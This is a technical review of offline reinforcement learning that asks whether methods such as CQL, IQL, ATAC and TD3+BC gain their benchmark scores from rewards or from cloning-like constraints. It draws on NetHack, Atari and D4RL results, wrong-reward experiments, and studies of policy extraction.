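| NetHack | Large, since the bot never won | No, the score accumulates | Few |

AntMaze meets all three conditions, and offline RL has its largest lead over cloning there. The expert log from Procgen is close to $C^* = 1$, where cloning has the better guarantee. The result on robomimic's paired log is harder to reconcile with the theory, because BCQ did worse than cloning even though the log's clearly marked failures should have suited BCQ. The log may have been too small for reliable estimates, and the theory does not cover neural networks.

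The crossing point may also explain the effect of many Procgen levels. Adding levels adds states, and the $C^* - 1$ required for RL to beat imitation grows in proportion to $\sqrt{|S|}$, so the log has to be further from optimal. If every level has its own states, going from one level to 200 with the same amount of data raises the required $C^* - 1$ by a factor of about 14. This fits with offline RL doing worse than imitation on the mixed logs with 200 levels.

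NetHack is an extreme case, because few states ever repeat. Neither bound gives a useful guarantee there, although the long episodes and flawed bot should favour learning from rewards. The log contains no winning game, so $C^*$ is infinite relative to a policy that wins. Even relative to the best policy that the log covers, $|S|$ is so large that both bounds exceed the largest possible loss. The guarantee for the logarithmic loss does not depend on the number of states, but it assumes that the set of candidate policies includes the logged one, which fails if the clone's memory is too short to match AutoAscend's. The outcome on NetHack depends on how well a network generalises from one dungeon to another, which none of these theorems covers.

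## Whether the constraint explains the scores

The theory doesn't settle the NetHack result, so the claim that offline methods get their scores there mainly by cloning has to rest on experiments. Kurenkov and colleagues based their version of the claim on observations from Katakomba.

1. Methods with no policy constraint fail.
2. Every method that scores contains a cloning term.
3. Strengthening that term raises the score.
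4. None of these methods beats plain cloning.

Therefore cloning does the work, and the rewards add little.

Premises 1 and 2 can show only that a constraint is necessary. Ordinary Q-learning on a narrow log produces inflated Q-values, so a method may need a constraint to get usable values but still get most of its score from those values. The conclusion requires the constraint to be sufficient, meaning that a method with the constraint but no useful rewards would score just as well. Premise 4 comes closest to showing this, because plain cloning is such a method. Premise 3 gives weaker support. If the score keeps rising until the method becomes a clone, the rewards did not help at those settings, but a badly trained Q-function would produce the same trend.

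### Unconstrained methods that learned well

REM, the only method in Katakomba without a constraint, scored zero on NetHack. But REM and other unconstrained methods did very well on Atari. The table shows Agarwal and colleagues' results for methods trained only on the stored games. QR-DQN learns the whole distribution of possible returns for each action instead of the average.

| Offline method | Median score (fully trained DQN = 100%) | Games above fully trained DQN, of 60 |
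|---|---|---|
| DQN, original optimiser | 83.4% | 17 |
| DQN, Adam optimiser | 111.9% | 41 |
| Averaged ensemble of Q-functions | 112.1% | 43 |
| QR-DQN | 118.9% | 45 |
| REM | 123.8% | 49 |

The two DQN rows differ mainly in the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the network's weights. An unconstrained method can therefore fail for reasons unrelated to its lack of a constraint. The scores are somewhat inflated, because the agents overfitted late in training and Agarwal and colleagues tested them in the games to find the best stopping point.

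They also revisited one of the experiments in which Fujimoto, Meger and Precup had seen DDPG fail. They stored the million transitions that a DDPG agent generated while learning to control a simulated robot, then trained other algorithms on them. TD3 without a cloning term clearly outperformed the agent that had gathered the data, and did about as well as BCQ, which is restricted to actions like the logged ones.

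A defender of premise 1 can reply that the broad Atari log served the same purpose as the constraint, because almost every inflated value estimate conflicts with some logged example. The data support this. When Agarwal and colleagues kept a random 10% of the trajectories, REM and QR-DQN still roughly matched a fully trained DQN on most of the five games they tried. With 1%, both scored far worse. Breadth mattered more than quality. Agents trained on only the first tenth of DQN's experience, when it still played badly, beat the best policy in that part of the log on most games. On the same Atari games, standard methods had done worse than the logged policy when a single half-trained agent produced the log.

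The number of transitions cannot explain REM's failure on NetHack. Each Katakomba dataset has at least 13 million, while a tenth of the Atari log has about 5 million per game. But the Katakomba transitions come from one bot that mostly does the same thing in the same situation, in a game with 121 actions. Premise 1 therefore needs the qualification that methods with no constraint fail on narrow logs.

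### Pessimism from disagreement

SAC-N and its successor EDAC are harder to fit into the argument, because they scored well on narrow logs too. SAC-N is the soft actor-critic algorithm with $N$ Q-functions instead of two, and its target uses the lowest of the $N$ estimates:

$$y = r + \gamma\Big(\min_{i=1,\dots,N} Q_i(s',a') - \eta\log\pi(a'|s')\Big), \qquad a'\sim\pi(\cdot|s'),$$

where the term with $\eta$ is SAC's usual bonus for spreading probability over actions. Nothing in the formula refers to the logged policy. *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (2021), which introduced both methods, reports that they matched or beat the best earlier results on all of D4RL's walking-robot tasks, which cover three robots with six logs each.

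Taking the minimum works because the networks' estimates are close together where they have data and spread out where they do not. If the $N$ estimates for an action are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the lowest is on average about $0.56\sigma$ below the mean for two networks, $1.16\sigma$ for five, $2.25\sigma$ for 50 and $2.75\sigma$ for 200. Suppose the best logged action in the earlier state is worth 2, with a standard deviation of 0.1 across the networks, and the unseen action has a guessed value of 3.

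| Networks | Logged action | Unseen action, scatter 0.5 | Unseen action, scatter 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.94 | 2.72 | 2.44 |
| 5 | 1.88 | 2.42 | 1.84 |
| 50 | 1.78 | 1.88 | 0.75 |
| 200 | 1.73 | 1.63 | 0.25 |

Five networks are enough to rule out the unseen action if they disagree strongly about it, but even 50 are too few if they disagree half as much. EDAC adds a training term that makes the networks disagree more, which corresponds to moving one column to the right. On the Hopper logs, SAC-N needed 200 to 500 networks and EDAC fewer than 50. This also helps explain why, in an earlier result, the lowest of 20 estimates on Hopper's medium-expert log was still about 24,000 too high.

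SAC-N needed far fewer networks on the more varied replay logs, where it worked well with five or fewer. Broad data and a large ensemble can therefore partly replace each other, as the defender of premise 1 would expect. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise describes the minimum as a conservative estimate that limits how far overestimated values spread.

So counting ensemble pessimism as a constraint keeps premise 1 true but makes premise 2 false, because this constraint is not a cloning term. CQL, AWAC, IQL and TD3+BC each become a clone at some setting, but raising $N$ in SAC-N doesn't produce one. The ensemble lowers an action's value when the networks' estimates of it differ, regardless of how often the action appears in the log, so a rare action keeps its value if the estimates are close. The world-model method that beat cloning on Procgen also had no cloning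 term.

Premise 2 has a further problem even for the methods that fit it, because a loss can contain a cloning term that doesn't determine the result. For instance, the offline RL methods on NetHack failed without the change in score as their reward. The choice of reward would not have affected a clone, because a clone doesn't use rewards.

### How much constraint is best

The evidence for premise 3 is one sweep of CQL on NetHack. It can't show what would happen with AWAC or IQL, or on another benchmark. On D4RL, the answer depends on the logged dataset.

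Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tuned CQL separately for each of 15 logs from the walking robots. They tried penalty weights of 0.1, 1, 10 and 100, with two training runs each, and kept the best.

| Best penalty weight | Logs |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | All three random logs; HalfCheetah medium and medium-replay |
| 1 | Hopper medium |
| 10 | Hopper medium-replay, medium-expert and expert; Walker2d medium, medium-replay, medium-expert and expert |
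| 100 | HalfCheetah medium-expert and expert |

The weakest penalty scored best on five logs and the strongest on two. With two runs per setting, neighbouring weights are hard to tell apart, but the HalfCheetah results fit the expectation that the penalty should be small when the logged policy is mediocre and large when much of the log comes from an expert. TD3+BC was also sensitive to its constant, and its scores fell on some tasks when the constant was moved in either direction. Premise 3 is therefore true of CQL on NetHack over the range tested, but false as a general claim.

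A single weight may also be the wrong thing to vary. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (*Generalization in offline RL*, 2026) argue that performance in new environments depends less on how pessimistic the values are than on the pattern of the pessimism. They test this on a two-jointed robot arm whose shoulder sits somewhere on a circle and whose hand must reach the centre. The network trains on four shoulder positions, a quarter turn apart, and is tested on all the others. The right action is the same after any rotation, so a network generalises well if it learns to ignore it.

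In one experiment, a network was trained to reproduce deliberately pessimistic target values. When the pessimism was the same in all four positions, test performance stayed close to optimal even when the values were too low by ten times the largest possible return. When it differed between positions, performance on new positions got worse as the pessimism grew. The same study also proved, for infinitely wide networks, that a mildly pessimistic value function with the wrong pattern can generalise worse than an extremely pessimistic one with the right pattern.

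In practice the log determines the pattern of pessimism, because a method is more pessimistic where the log has fewer examples. If a log contains a move in one room but not in an equivalent room, the learned values would differ for no good reason. NetHack and Procgen test policies in environments that the log does not contain, so such differences could contribute to the poor results of offline RL there. Nobody varied the pattern in those experiments, and the robot arm is a much simpler case. But sweeping a penalty weight would miss the problem, because it changes only the amount of pessimism.

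### Tuning and the number of test runs

Premise 4 compares the methods' scores, which depend on how many versions of each method the researchers could try. In Katakomba, they ran a separate search for settings only for CQL. *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* (Kurenkov and Kolesnikov, 2021) shows how much the number of versions tried can matter.

Kurenkov and Kolesnikov define the online evaluation budget as the number of trained policies that can be run in the real environment before choosing one. A hospital might be able to run only one, while a researcher with a simulator can run hundreds. Papers usually report the best result from all the settings tried, which assumes a budget large enough to run a policy from every setting. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov instead compute the average result of picking $B$ of the trained policies at random, running them and keeping the best.

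They applied this to published results on a Hopper benchmark with 3 settings for cloning and 30 for CQL. The table shows returns.

| Policies tried | Cloning | CQL | BCQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,794 | 1,773 | 1,325 |
| 2 | 2,057 | 1,954 | 1,605 |
| 3 | 2,179 | 2,072 | 1,742 |
| 8 | | 2,391 | 1,986 |
| 30 | | 2,832 | |

The cloning column implies that its three policies scored about 1,390, 1,813 and 2,179. One picked at random scores 1,794 on average. The better of two averages 2,057, since it is 1,813 for one of the three possible pairs and 2,179 for the other two. CQL's average setting scored about the same as cloning's, but its best of 30 scored 30% higher than cloning's best of 3. Reporting only the best scores would make CQL look clearly better, yet someone who could test three policies or fewer would do better with cloning. A wider search for cloning might have closed part of the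 gap at the bottom of the table.

To remove that imbalance, Kurenkov and Kolesnikov gave cloning, CQL and TD3+BC equal search budgets on problems in energy management, finance and industrial control. Cloning was again competitive when they could test only a few policies, and the ranking of the methods changed with the budget.

Testing only a few policies favours cloning, because cloning has few settings to get wrong. When a study runs each offline method at one borrowed setting and finds that none beats cloning, the result may reflect how the methods perform at a typical setting, not at their best one. Premise 4 is then good advice for someone who can't test many policies, but it doesn't show where the methods' scores come from.

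Differences in tuning do not explain every case in which cloning beats offline RL. On Procgen, the offline methods had more settings to search than cloning did and still lost on 200 levels. Outside Procgen and NetHack, though, cloning is often not the best method. Some offline methods beat it on AntMaze, the TriFinger robots and StarCraft II.

### Training on the wrong rewards

A more direct way to test whether rewards matter is to replace them with wrong ones and keep everything else the same. If a constrained method scores equally well, the constraint and the data are enough to produce that score. Li and colleagues did this with about 16,000 trained agents. They used three wrong rewards: zero at every step, a random number between 0 and 1 at every step, and the true reward with its sign reversed, which an agent should maximise by doing badly.

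They trained CQL, IQL, the Decision Transformer, ATAC (adversarially trained actor critic) and the closely related PSPI. ATAC and PSPI are explicitly and provably pessimistic. Both train a critic to give the learned policy low values as long as those values still fit the logged transitions. Each final score is an average over ten training runs with 50 episodes each. The table shows ATAC's D4RL scores.

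| Log | Logged policies | Cloning | True reward | Zero | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random | 1.2 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 40.7 | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 27.2 | 35.9 | 47.4 | 33.7 | 31.1 | 40.3 |
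| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

Any explanation of the scores has to account for different results on Hopper and HalfCheetah. On Hopper's medium log, an agent trained on reversed rewards scored 91.5, well above the cloned policy and above the same algorithm trained on the true rewards. On HalfCheetah, ATAC trained on wrong rewards was at best slightly better than cloning, and it was far worse on the medium-expert log.

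### Why a wrong reward can produce a good policy

A Hopper episode stops when the robot falls, so better policies leave longer trajectories. On the medium log, the return is almost proportional to the length. Li and colleagues call this pattern a length bias. Every HalfCheetah episode, by contrast, lasts 1,000 steps no matter how badly the robot runs.

Pessimism makes this pattern affect the robot's behaviour. Li and colleagues deleted the transition in which the robot falls, so the record stops just before the fall, and the log contains no action for the state that comes next. A pessimistic method gives every action there a very low value, and the recursion for Q-values passes that value back to the steps that led to it. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, ATAC's settings allow values as low as −200. We can compare a robot whose record ends after 20 steps with one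 that stays within the log indefinitely, first with zero rewards and then with a reward of −0.5 at every step.

| Value assumed where the log ends | Zero reward: ends at 20 | Zero reward: goes on | Reward −0.5: ends at 20 | Reward −0.5: goes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −200 | −163.6 | 0 | −172.7 | −50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −9.1 | −50 |

With the pessimistic value, continuing is better under both rewards, because −200 is worse than any sequence of logged rewards. Without pessimism, a robot that loses 0.5 at every step does best to fall as soon as it can. The fall had to be deleted from the log because, if it had stayed as a recorded ending with nothing after it, falling would have counted as staying within the data.

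Li and colleagues call the tendency a survival instinct and state it as a constrained problem. Let $\tilde r$ be the wrong reward and let the cost $c(s,a)$ be 1 if the log never contains action $a$ in state $s$, and 0 otherwise. A sufficiently pessimistic method approximately solves

$$\max_\pi V^\pi_{\tilde r} \quad\text{subject to}\quad V^\pi_{c} \le 0,$$

so it maximises the reward it was given among policies that never leave the log. If all such policies are good at the true task, any reward will do. They conclude that a pessimistic method learns well if the rewards are correct or if the data has this kind of favourable bias. The theorem assumes that the log covers the best policy and ignores the difficulty of training the networks.

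Episode lengths support the explanation. In Hopper's medium log, episodes lasted 457 steps on average, and the clone's lasted 541. ATAC with zero rewards kept the robot up for essentially the full 1,000 steps. In the random log, episodes lasted 22 steps, while those of ATAC with reversed rewards lasted 959.

Most of that agent's score of 30.5 probably comes from not falling. Hopper's true reward is 1 per step for staying upright plus the forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort, so a robot that stands still for 1,000 steps scores about 31. PSPI, trained with reversed rewards on the medium-replay log, also ran full-length episodes and scored 31.0. Reversed rewards penalise moving forward, so standing still is the least penalised way to stay upright.

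The medium-replay log makes this possible because it contains many policies, which stay upright in different ways, from standing to hopping fast. Pessimism rules out falling, and the reward determines which of the remaining behaviours the method learns. ATAC scored 101.5 on this log with the true reward and between 48.1 and 77.2 with wrong rewards. More varied data raises the best score a method can reach but makes it depend more on a correct reward.

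HalfCheetah has no falls to avoid, so no logged policy is safer than another. On its medium log, ATAC scored about the same as the clone when trained with wrong rewards, and only the true rewards raised its score, by about nine points. The medium-expert log contains both mediocre and excellent running, and the wrong rewards did not favour the excellent half.

On expert logs, every policy that stays within the data behaves like the expert. All five algorithms reached expert level on Walker2d and HalfCheetah when trained with wrong rewards. A high score on an expert log therefore does not show whether a method uses rewards.

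### Where the experiment is weak

Li and colleagues chose each method's settings separately for every log and every kind of reward, by running the policies and measuring their true scores. They tried at most four settings, which mostly controlled the degree of pessimism, and used new random seeds for the final runs. Such a small search cannot explain how the agents learned to hop, but their success does depend on someone knowing how pessimistic to be. The choice could also go wrong, because each setting had only two tuning runs. PSPI with random rewards on Hopper's medium-expert log scored 101.1 in the tuning runs and 58.8 in the ten final runs.

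Deleting the falls is a larger problem for CQL and IQL. Li and colleagues checked its effect by also training on the true rewards with the falls deleted.

| Log and method | Cloning | True reward | True reward, falls deleted | Zero reward | Reversed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium, IQL | 53.3 | 57.4 | 43.0 | 53.1 | 63.0 |
| Hopper medium, CQL | 53.3 | 85.0 | 46.3 | 55.0 | 89.0 |
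| Hopper medium-replay, IQL | 26.7 | 61.0 | 6.1 | 16.5 | 3.5 |
| Hopper medium-replay, CQL | 26.7 | 79.7 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 5.8 |
| Walker2d medium, IQL | 68.1 | 78.4 | 39.3 | 62.8 | 53.3 |
| Walker2d medium, CQL | 68.1 | 81.4 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 14.5 |

Removing the falls from these logs barely changed ATAC's scores, but it made CQL fail on Walker2d even with the true rewards. CQL's low scores with wrong rewards are therefore no evidence that it needs the true ones. Li and colleagues suggest that training becomes unstable when the log doesn't record the end of any episode.

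If every reward is zero and no episode ends, IQL's equations have only one solution, in which all Q-values and state values are zero. Every advantage is then zero, every weight is 1, and the policy loss is the cloning loss. On 8 of the 15 logs, zero-reward IQL scored within 1.5 points of the cloned policy. On most of the others it did worse, perhaps because the networks never quite learned to output zero. IQL never evaluates unseen actions, so it does not assign low values where the logged data runs out, and without rewards it adds nothing to cloning.

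### Staying in the data and copying actions

ATAC with zero rewards beat cloning by more than eight points on 6 of the 15 logs, all from Hopper and Walker2d, the two robots that can fall. It had no information about the task, so its advantage came from the constraint. The constraint therefore cannot have been a form of copying, although the argument at the start of this section equates it with cloning.

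Suppose that in some state the logged robot goes left nine times out of ten and falls soon afterwards each time, which ends the record. The tenth time it goes right and continues. A clone goes left 90% of the time. A pessimistic method with zero rewards always goes right, since only that choice leads to more logged states. Both choose only logged actions, but the pessimistic method accounts for where an action leads many steps later, which requires a value function even though there are no rewards to learn from. Cloning matches the log one action at a time and can easily end up in a state that the log does not cover.

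The experiment separates three possible sources of a score: copying the logged actions, staying within the logged data over a whole episode, and using the rewards. For ATAC on Hopper's medium log, copying accounts for about 53 points and staying within the data for another 41, while the rewards add nothing. On the medium-replay log, cloning scores 26.7, ATAC without useful rewards scores 65.7, and ATAC with the true rewards and the falls deleted scores 99.4, so staying within the data and using the rewards contribute similar amounts. On HalfCheetah's medium log, nearly all the improvement over cloning comes from the rewards.

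Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, shows the same effect with a different kind of length bias. For each of 15 tasks, Li and colleagues built a log from 10 runs of a script and 100 runs of the same script with noise added. They marked a success as a final state in which the robot can remain forever and cut off failures after 500 steps, so success was the only way to stay in the data indefinitely. On a peg-insertion task, cloning succeeded 58% of the time on new goals, ATAC with the true rewards 82% and ATAC with reversed rewards 92%. Cloning did better on several other tasks, including drawer opening, where it succeeded 88% of the time and ATAC with the true rewards 72%. Li and colleagues added the success markers, and the original environment, where every episode lasts 500 steps, would generally have no such bias.

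### Measuring the bias

Li and colleagues turn the experiment into a measure of how much a log favours good behaviour regardless of the reward. If $\hat J^*$ is an estimate of the best possible return, and $J_{\text{zero}}$, $J_{\text{rand}}$ and $J_{\text{neg}}$ are the true returns of agents trained on zero, random and reversed rewards, then

$$\text{estimated bias} = \frac{\hat J^*}{\max\{\hat J^* - \min(J_{\text{zero}}, J_{\text{rand}}, J_{\text{neg}}),\, 0\}}.$$

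The measure is large when even the worst of the three agents comes close to the best possible return. Using ATAC's scores and taking 100 as the best possible score, it is 11.8 for Hopper's medium log, 1.9 for its medium-replay log and 1.7 for HalfCheetah's medium log. On the Hopper and Walker2d expert logs, the worst agent scores above 100, so the measure is infinite.

The measure can mislead when the whole log is poor. It is 1.2 for Hopper's random log, close to the minimum of 1, because no agent scored near 100. But every agent trained with wrong rewards beat the one trained with the true rewards, so the true rewards didn't help on that log either. Comparing a method's scores with wrong and true rewards tests directly whether it uses its rewards. Li and colleagues recommend running such controls routinely on offline benchmarks, since a method can otherwise get credit for maximising returns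 when its score is mostly due to the log.

Other researchers have seen the same effect and begun to control for it. Li and colleagues note that Shin, Dragan and Brown had already found that a weighted cloning method learned well from zero or random rewards on the D4RL robots. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) trains IQL on each log with the true rewards and again with all rewards set to zero. On most of its tasks, the reward functions it learns from preferences score between the two, so these logs can be used to distinguish a good reward function from a bad one. The paper warns that on logs made up only of expert demonstrations, offline RL largely ignores the rewards and behaves like cloning. Because IQL without rewards is close to a clone, this control measures what the rewards add to copying. It would not detect the benefit that ATAC gets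 from staying in the data.

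## What the learned value function adds

When a method scores about as well with zero rewards as with the true ones, either its Q-function learned little from the rewards, or it learned something useful that never reached the policy. If the useful information exists and the policy ignores it, a better way of choosing actions would raise the score without any change to the values. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*

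### Same Q-function, different policies

Park and colleagues identify three ways an offline method can lose performance. The Q-function can be inaccurate (value learning), the step that turns it into a policy can use it badly (policy extraction), or the policy can act well in logged states but badly in the new ones it meets when it runs (generalisation). Most earlier researchers blamed value learning.

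To separate the effects of value learning and policy extraction, the experiments used only methods that train the Q-function without involving the policy. IQL qualifies, and so does SARSA, which learns the value of the logged policy. In tasks where a robot must reach any given goal, contrastive RL replaced SARSA. It also learns the logged policy's values, by training a classifier to distinguish states that followed an action in the log from unrelated ones. CQL, AWAC and TD3+BC don't qualify, because they use the learned policy's actions to train their critics.

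This separation let them extract several policies from one Q-function and train the Q-function and the policy on different amounts of data. If the score rises mainly when one of the two gets more data, that one is limiting performance. They tested a grid of data sizes for each of 16 combinations of environment and value method, with eight runs per cell, for a total of 15,488 runs.

They compared three ways to extract a policy from the learned value function. Weighted cloning is the policy step of AWAC and IQL. Constrained policy gradient, the policy step of TD3+BC, adjusts the policy's actions to increase $Q$ while a cloning term keeps them close to the logged actions. Best-of-$N$ sampling trains a clone, draws $N$ actions from it and takes the one with the highest Q-value.

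In best-of-$N$ sampling, $N$ limits how far the policy can move from the log, because no action can become more than $N$ times as likely as it is under the clone. In the state with logged probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and Q-values 0, 1 and 2, the policy with $N = 4$ plays the three actions 13%, 53% and 34% of the time. With $N = 32$, it plays the action with the highest Q-value 97% of the time.

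The table shows most of the results, averaged over each grid. Scores are comparable only within an environment. ExORL is a set of logs from agents that explored without any task reward.

| Environment | Values from | Weighted cloning | Constrained gradient | Best of $N$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze large, any goal | IQL | 51 | 58 | 58 |
| AntMaze large, any goal | Contrastive RL | 37 | 58 | 51 |
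| AntMaze large | IQL | 12 | 17 | 24 |
| AntMaze large | SARSA | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kitchen | IQL | 80 | 86 | 75 |
| Hopper medium | IQL | 53 | 52 | 43 |
| Walker2d medium | IQL | 73 | 81 | 68 |
| ExORL walker | IQL | 99 | 191 | 140 |
| ExORL walker | SARSA | 94 | 193 | 125 |
| ExORL cheetah | IQL | 71 | 101 | 77 |
| ExORL cheetah | SARSA | 78 | 131 | 89 |
| Robot arm, from images | IQL | 23 | 20 | 14 |

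The constrained gradient matched or beat weighted cloning in 15 of the 16 settings, counting the one-point difference on Hopper as a tie. The exception was the robot arm with IQL's values. The gaps were widest on the ExORL logs, which contain little behaviour worth copying. On the cheetah, with the same log and SARSA values, weighted cloning scored 78 and the constrained gradient scored 131, so the Q-function held much information that weighted cloning did not use.

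Changing the value method often mattered less than changing the extraction method. On the ExORL walker, switching from SARSA to IQL moved the gradient policy's score from 193 to 191, while switching from weighted cloning to the gradient roughly doubled the score. But on AntMaze with a fixed goal, a long stitching task, the quality of the values decided the result. SARSA's values led to a score of zero with every extraction method, while IQL's gave at least some successes.

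These scores are inflated for all three extraction methods because Park and colleagues chose the best setting for each cell after running the policies in the simulator. They also studied only continuous actions. When actions are discrete, as in NetHack and Procgen, a Q-function can choose the action directly, so their result cannot explain why CQL did badly there. It could still be relevant to AWAC and IQL, which use weighted cloning even with discrete actions.

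### Why weighted cloning underuses the values

Park and colleagues then varied the strength of the cloning term instead of picking the best value for each cell. On the any-goal AntMaze task, the performance of weighted cloning depended mainly on the amount of policy data at every temperature, so a better Q-function hardly helped. The gradient method depended on policy data when the cloning term was strong and on value data when it was weak. At an intermediate strength, it did well across the grid, even with 100,000 transitions. On the ExORL walker, weighted cloning stayed poor even at an inverse temperature of 100, which should make it almost greedy.

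Part of the reason is that the methods can reach different actions. Weighted cloning averages logged actions, so its output stays within their range. Suppose the logged actions in a state lie between −0.3 and 0.3, with an average of 0, and $Q = -(a-0.8)^2$. Weighted cloning can't go past 0.3. A policy that maximises $Q - k a^2$, where the cloning term $-k a^2$ pulls it towards the average, chooses $0.8/(1+k)$, which is 0.4 for $k = 1$ and 0.64 for $k = 0.25$. Going past 0.3 helps only if the Q-function is accurate there.

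Weighted cloning also learns from effectively fewer examples than the log contains. A transition with weight $e^{10}$ counts about 3,000 times as much as one with weight $e^2$. A standard measure of the effective number of examples is $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$. If the exponents follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, this is about 37% of a large log, and with standard deviation 2 it is about 2%. Lowering the temperature makes the policy greedier but also reduces the effective number of examples. On the smallest AntMaze log, Park and colleagues saw severe overfitting at an inverse temperature of 3.

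The weights are also always positive, so weighted cloning can reduce to plain cloning, as it does on the scripted log. The same problem arises in any continuous task where states rarely repeat.

The critic still matters with the constrained gradient, which Park and colleagues conclude practitioners should always prefer. TD3+BC uses this gradient and averaged 0.2 on four AntMaze logs where IQL, which uses weighted cloning, averaged 57.1. TD3+BC's critic evaluates the policy's own actions and seems to have learned poor values on these logs.

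Those AntMaze figures come from *Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, which also supports the case for better policy extraction. IQL trains its critic without using the policy, so replacing some of the imitated actions can only change the policy step. The replacement raised IQL's score from 57.1 to 70.8 on the AntMaze logs and from 48.7 to 61.5 on two kitchen logs.

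The better extraction method still contains a cloning term, and TD3+BC failed on most logs without that term. Best-of-$N$ sampling needs a clone to propose its candidates. So although the study shows that limiting the distance from the logged actions lets the values influence the policy more than reweighting those actions does, it does not show that a policy can do without the constraint.

### States that appear only when the policy runs

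To study generalisation, Park and colleagues measured the squared distance between a policy's actions and a near-optimal expert's on the training states, on held-out states from the same log, and on the states the policy itself visited. They then let policies trained offline with IQL continue learning in the simulator on six D4RL tasks from AntMaze, the kitchen and the robotic hand.

In many of the tasks, the distance shrank only on the policy's own states. It often stayed flat on training and held-out states, even though the policies were now collecting ideal data. The distance on the policy's own states also predicted the score best. The policies had apparently learned about as much as they could about logged states from offline training, and the remaining shortfall in performance came from elsewhere. Squared distance can mislead when several actions are equally good, but Park and colleagues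 found that it tracked performance closely.

A clone's performance also depends on how its network generalises. Park and colleagues trained two clones on the any-goal AntMaze task, giving one the robot's position as plain coordinates and the other the same information through an invertible transformation. The two clones had nearly identical errors on training and held-out states, but their scores were far apart. A gap between two methods can therefore come from how their networks generalise, even if neither uses rewards.

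More varied data helps. When Park and colleagues added noise to the expert that recorded the logs, IQL generally scored higher, even though the logged actions got worse. The noise took the robot to more of the states that a learned policy might reach. The wider coverage could also explain why CQL did so well on the noisy drawer logs.

They also tried to improve the policy while it runs. On-the-fly policy extraction (OPEX) moves each action a small way up the slope of the frozen Q-function:

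$$a \leftarrow a + \beta\,\nabla_a Q(s,a).$$

If the policy proposes an action of 0.2, the Q-function's slope there is 5 and $\beta = 0.02$, the robot takes $0.2 + 0.02 \times 5 = 0.3$. A variant, test-time training, updates the policy's weights on the states it meets, with a penalty for moving away from the offline policy. Neither method updates the Q-function on data from the new runs.

On eight tasks, with eight training runs each, OPEX and test-time training both improved on plain IQL and on best-of-$N$ sampling in many cases, often by a wide margin. The gains came from information already in the Q-function about states outside the log, which weighted cloning had not transferred to the policy. Test-time training uses states encountered during evaluation, so it is not strictly offline. OPEX needs no additional training, but the user has to choose $\beta$.

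### The pattern of pessimism

A policy may also have to act in an entirely new environment, such as when the robot arm's shoulder is in a new position. For that setting, Weltevrede and colleagues prove under what conditions an infinitely wide network generalises well despite extreme pessimism.

The policy is optimal at the test positions with high probability if the pessimism follows the same pattern at every training position and the value of the best action exceeds that of the others by a large enough margin. The required margin depends on the network and the data, but not on the amount of pessimism, which can be arbitrarily large.

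The table gives the robot arm's return at new shoulder positions, averaged over 50 runs with ordinary finite networks. A perfect policy earns about 1. "Size" is the largest gap between the true and the pessimistic value.

| Size of the pessimism | Same pattern at each position | Different patterns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.23 |

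More pessimism helped when the pattern was right, probably because pushing down the worse actions widens the margin the theorem requires. With different patterns, the 0.23 overstates the effect on generalisation, since the return at the training positions also dropped to 0.51 in that row. Training performance was perfect in the two rows above it, so the losses there come from generalisation alone.

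The researchers then ran real offline RL on logs from a single shoulder position, using the fact that quarter turns don't change the right action. The usual way to do this is to add rotated copies to the training data. Another is to add a consistency loss, which penalises the policy network when its outputs for an observation and its rotated copy differ. These are IQL's returns at new positions, averaged over 20 runs.

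| Log | No rotations | Rotated copies | Consistency loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Mixed | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Suboptimal | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.85 |

All of these changes affect only the policy. IQL's critic is trained the same way in every column, so on the mixed log a better policy step raised the return from 0.34 to 0.96 without better value estimates. CQL gave similar results. A plain clone with the same consistency loss might do just as well on the expert log, which contains few mistakes to avoid.

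The method requires knowing the symmetry in advance, and the arm is a simple test. Nobody has a comparable list of transformations that connects one NetHack dungeon or Procgen level to another. Still, the result weakens the idea that offline RL did badly on many Procgen levels only because it was too pessimistic.

### Clones that can represent the whole log

A fair test of what the Q-function adds compares the offline RL method with a clone whose policy network is equally capable. Most older comparisons used a Gaussian clone. It predicts one average action with some spread around it, so it steers at the obstacle in the earlier driving example.

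Diffusion models avoid the problem. They learn to turn random noise into a realistic action over several small steps, so some noise samples end up on the left and others on the right. Consistency models do the same in one or two steps. Ding trained both as clones on 20 D4RL logs, without rewards. The diffusion clone matched or beat the Gaussian clone on all 20, and the consistency clone beat the Gaussian clone on 14. Here are the average scores, next to older methods that do use rewards.

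| Tasks | Gaussian clone | Consistency clone | Diffusion clone | One-step RL | TD3+BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robots, 9 logs | 51.9 | 69.7 | 76.3 | 76.1 | 75.3 |
| AntMaze, 6 logs | 16.7 | 44.1 | 41.2 | 20.9 | 27.3 |

On the walking robots, the diffusion clone scored within two points of CQL (77.6) and IQL (77.0). On the kitchen logs it scored 61.1, ahead of CQL's 48.2 and IQL's 53.3. Much of the apparent benefit of offline RL over cloning was therefore due to the weakness of the Gaussian clone. On AntMaze, however, IQL's average of 63 in its original benchmark is still well ahead of every clone.

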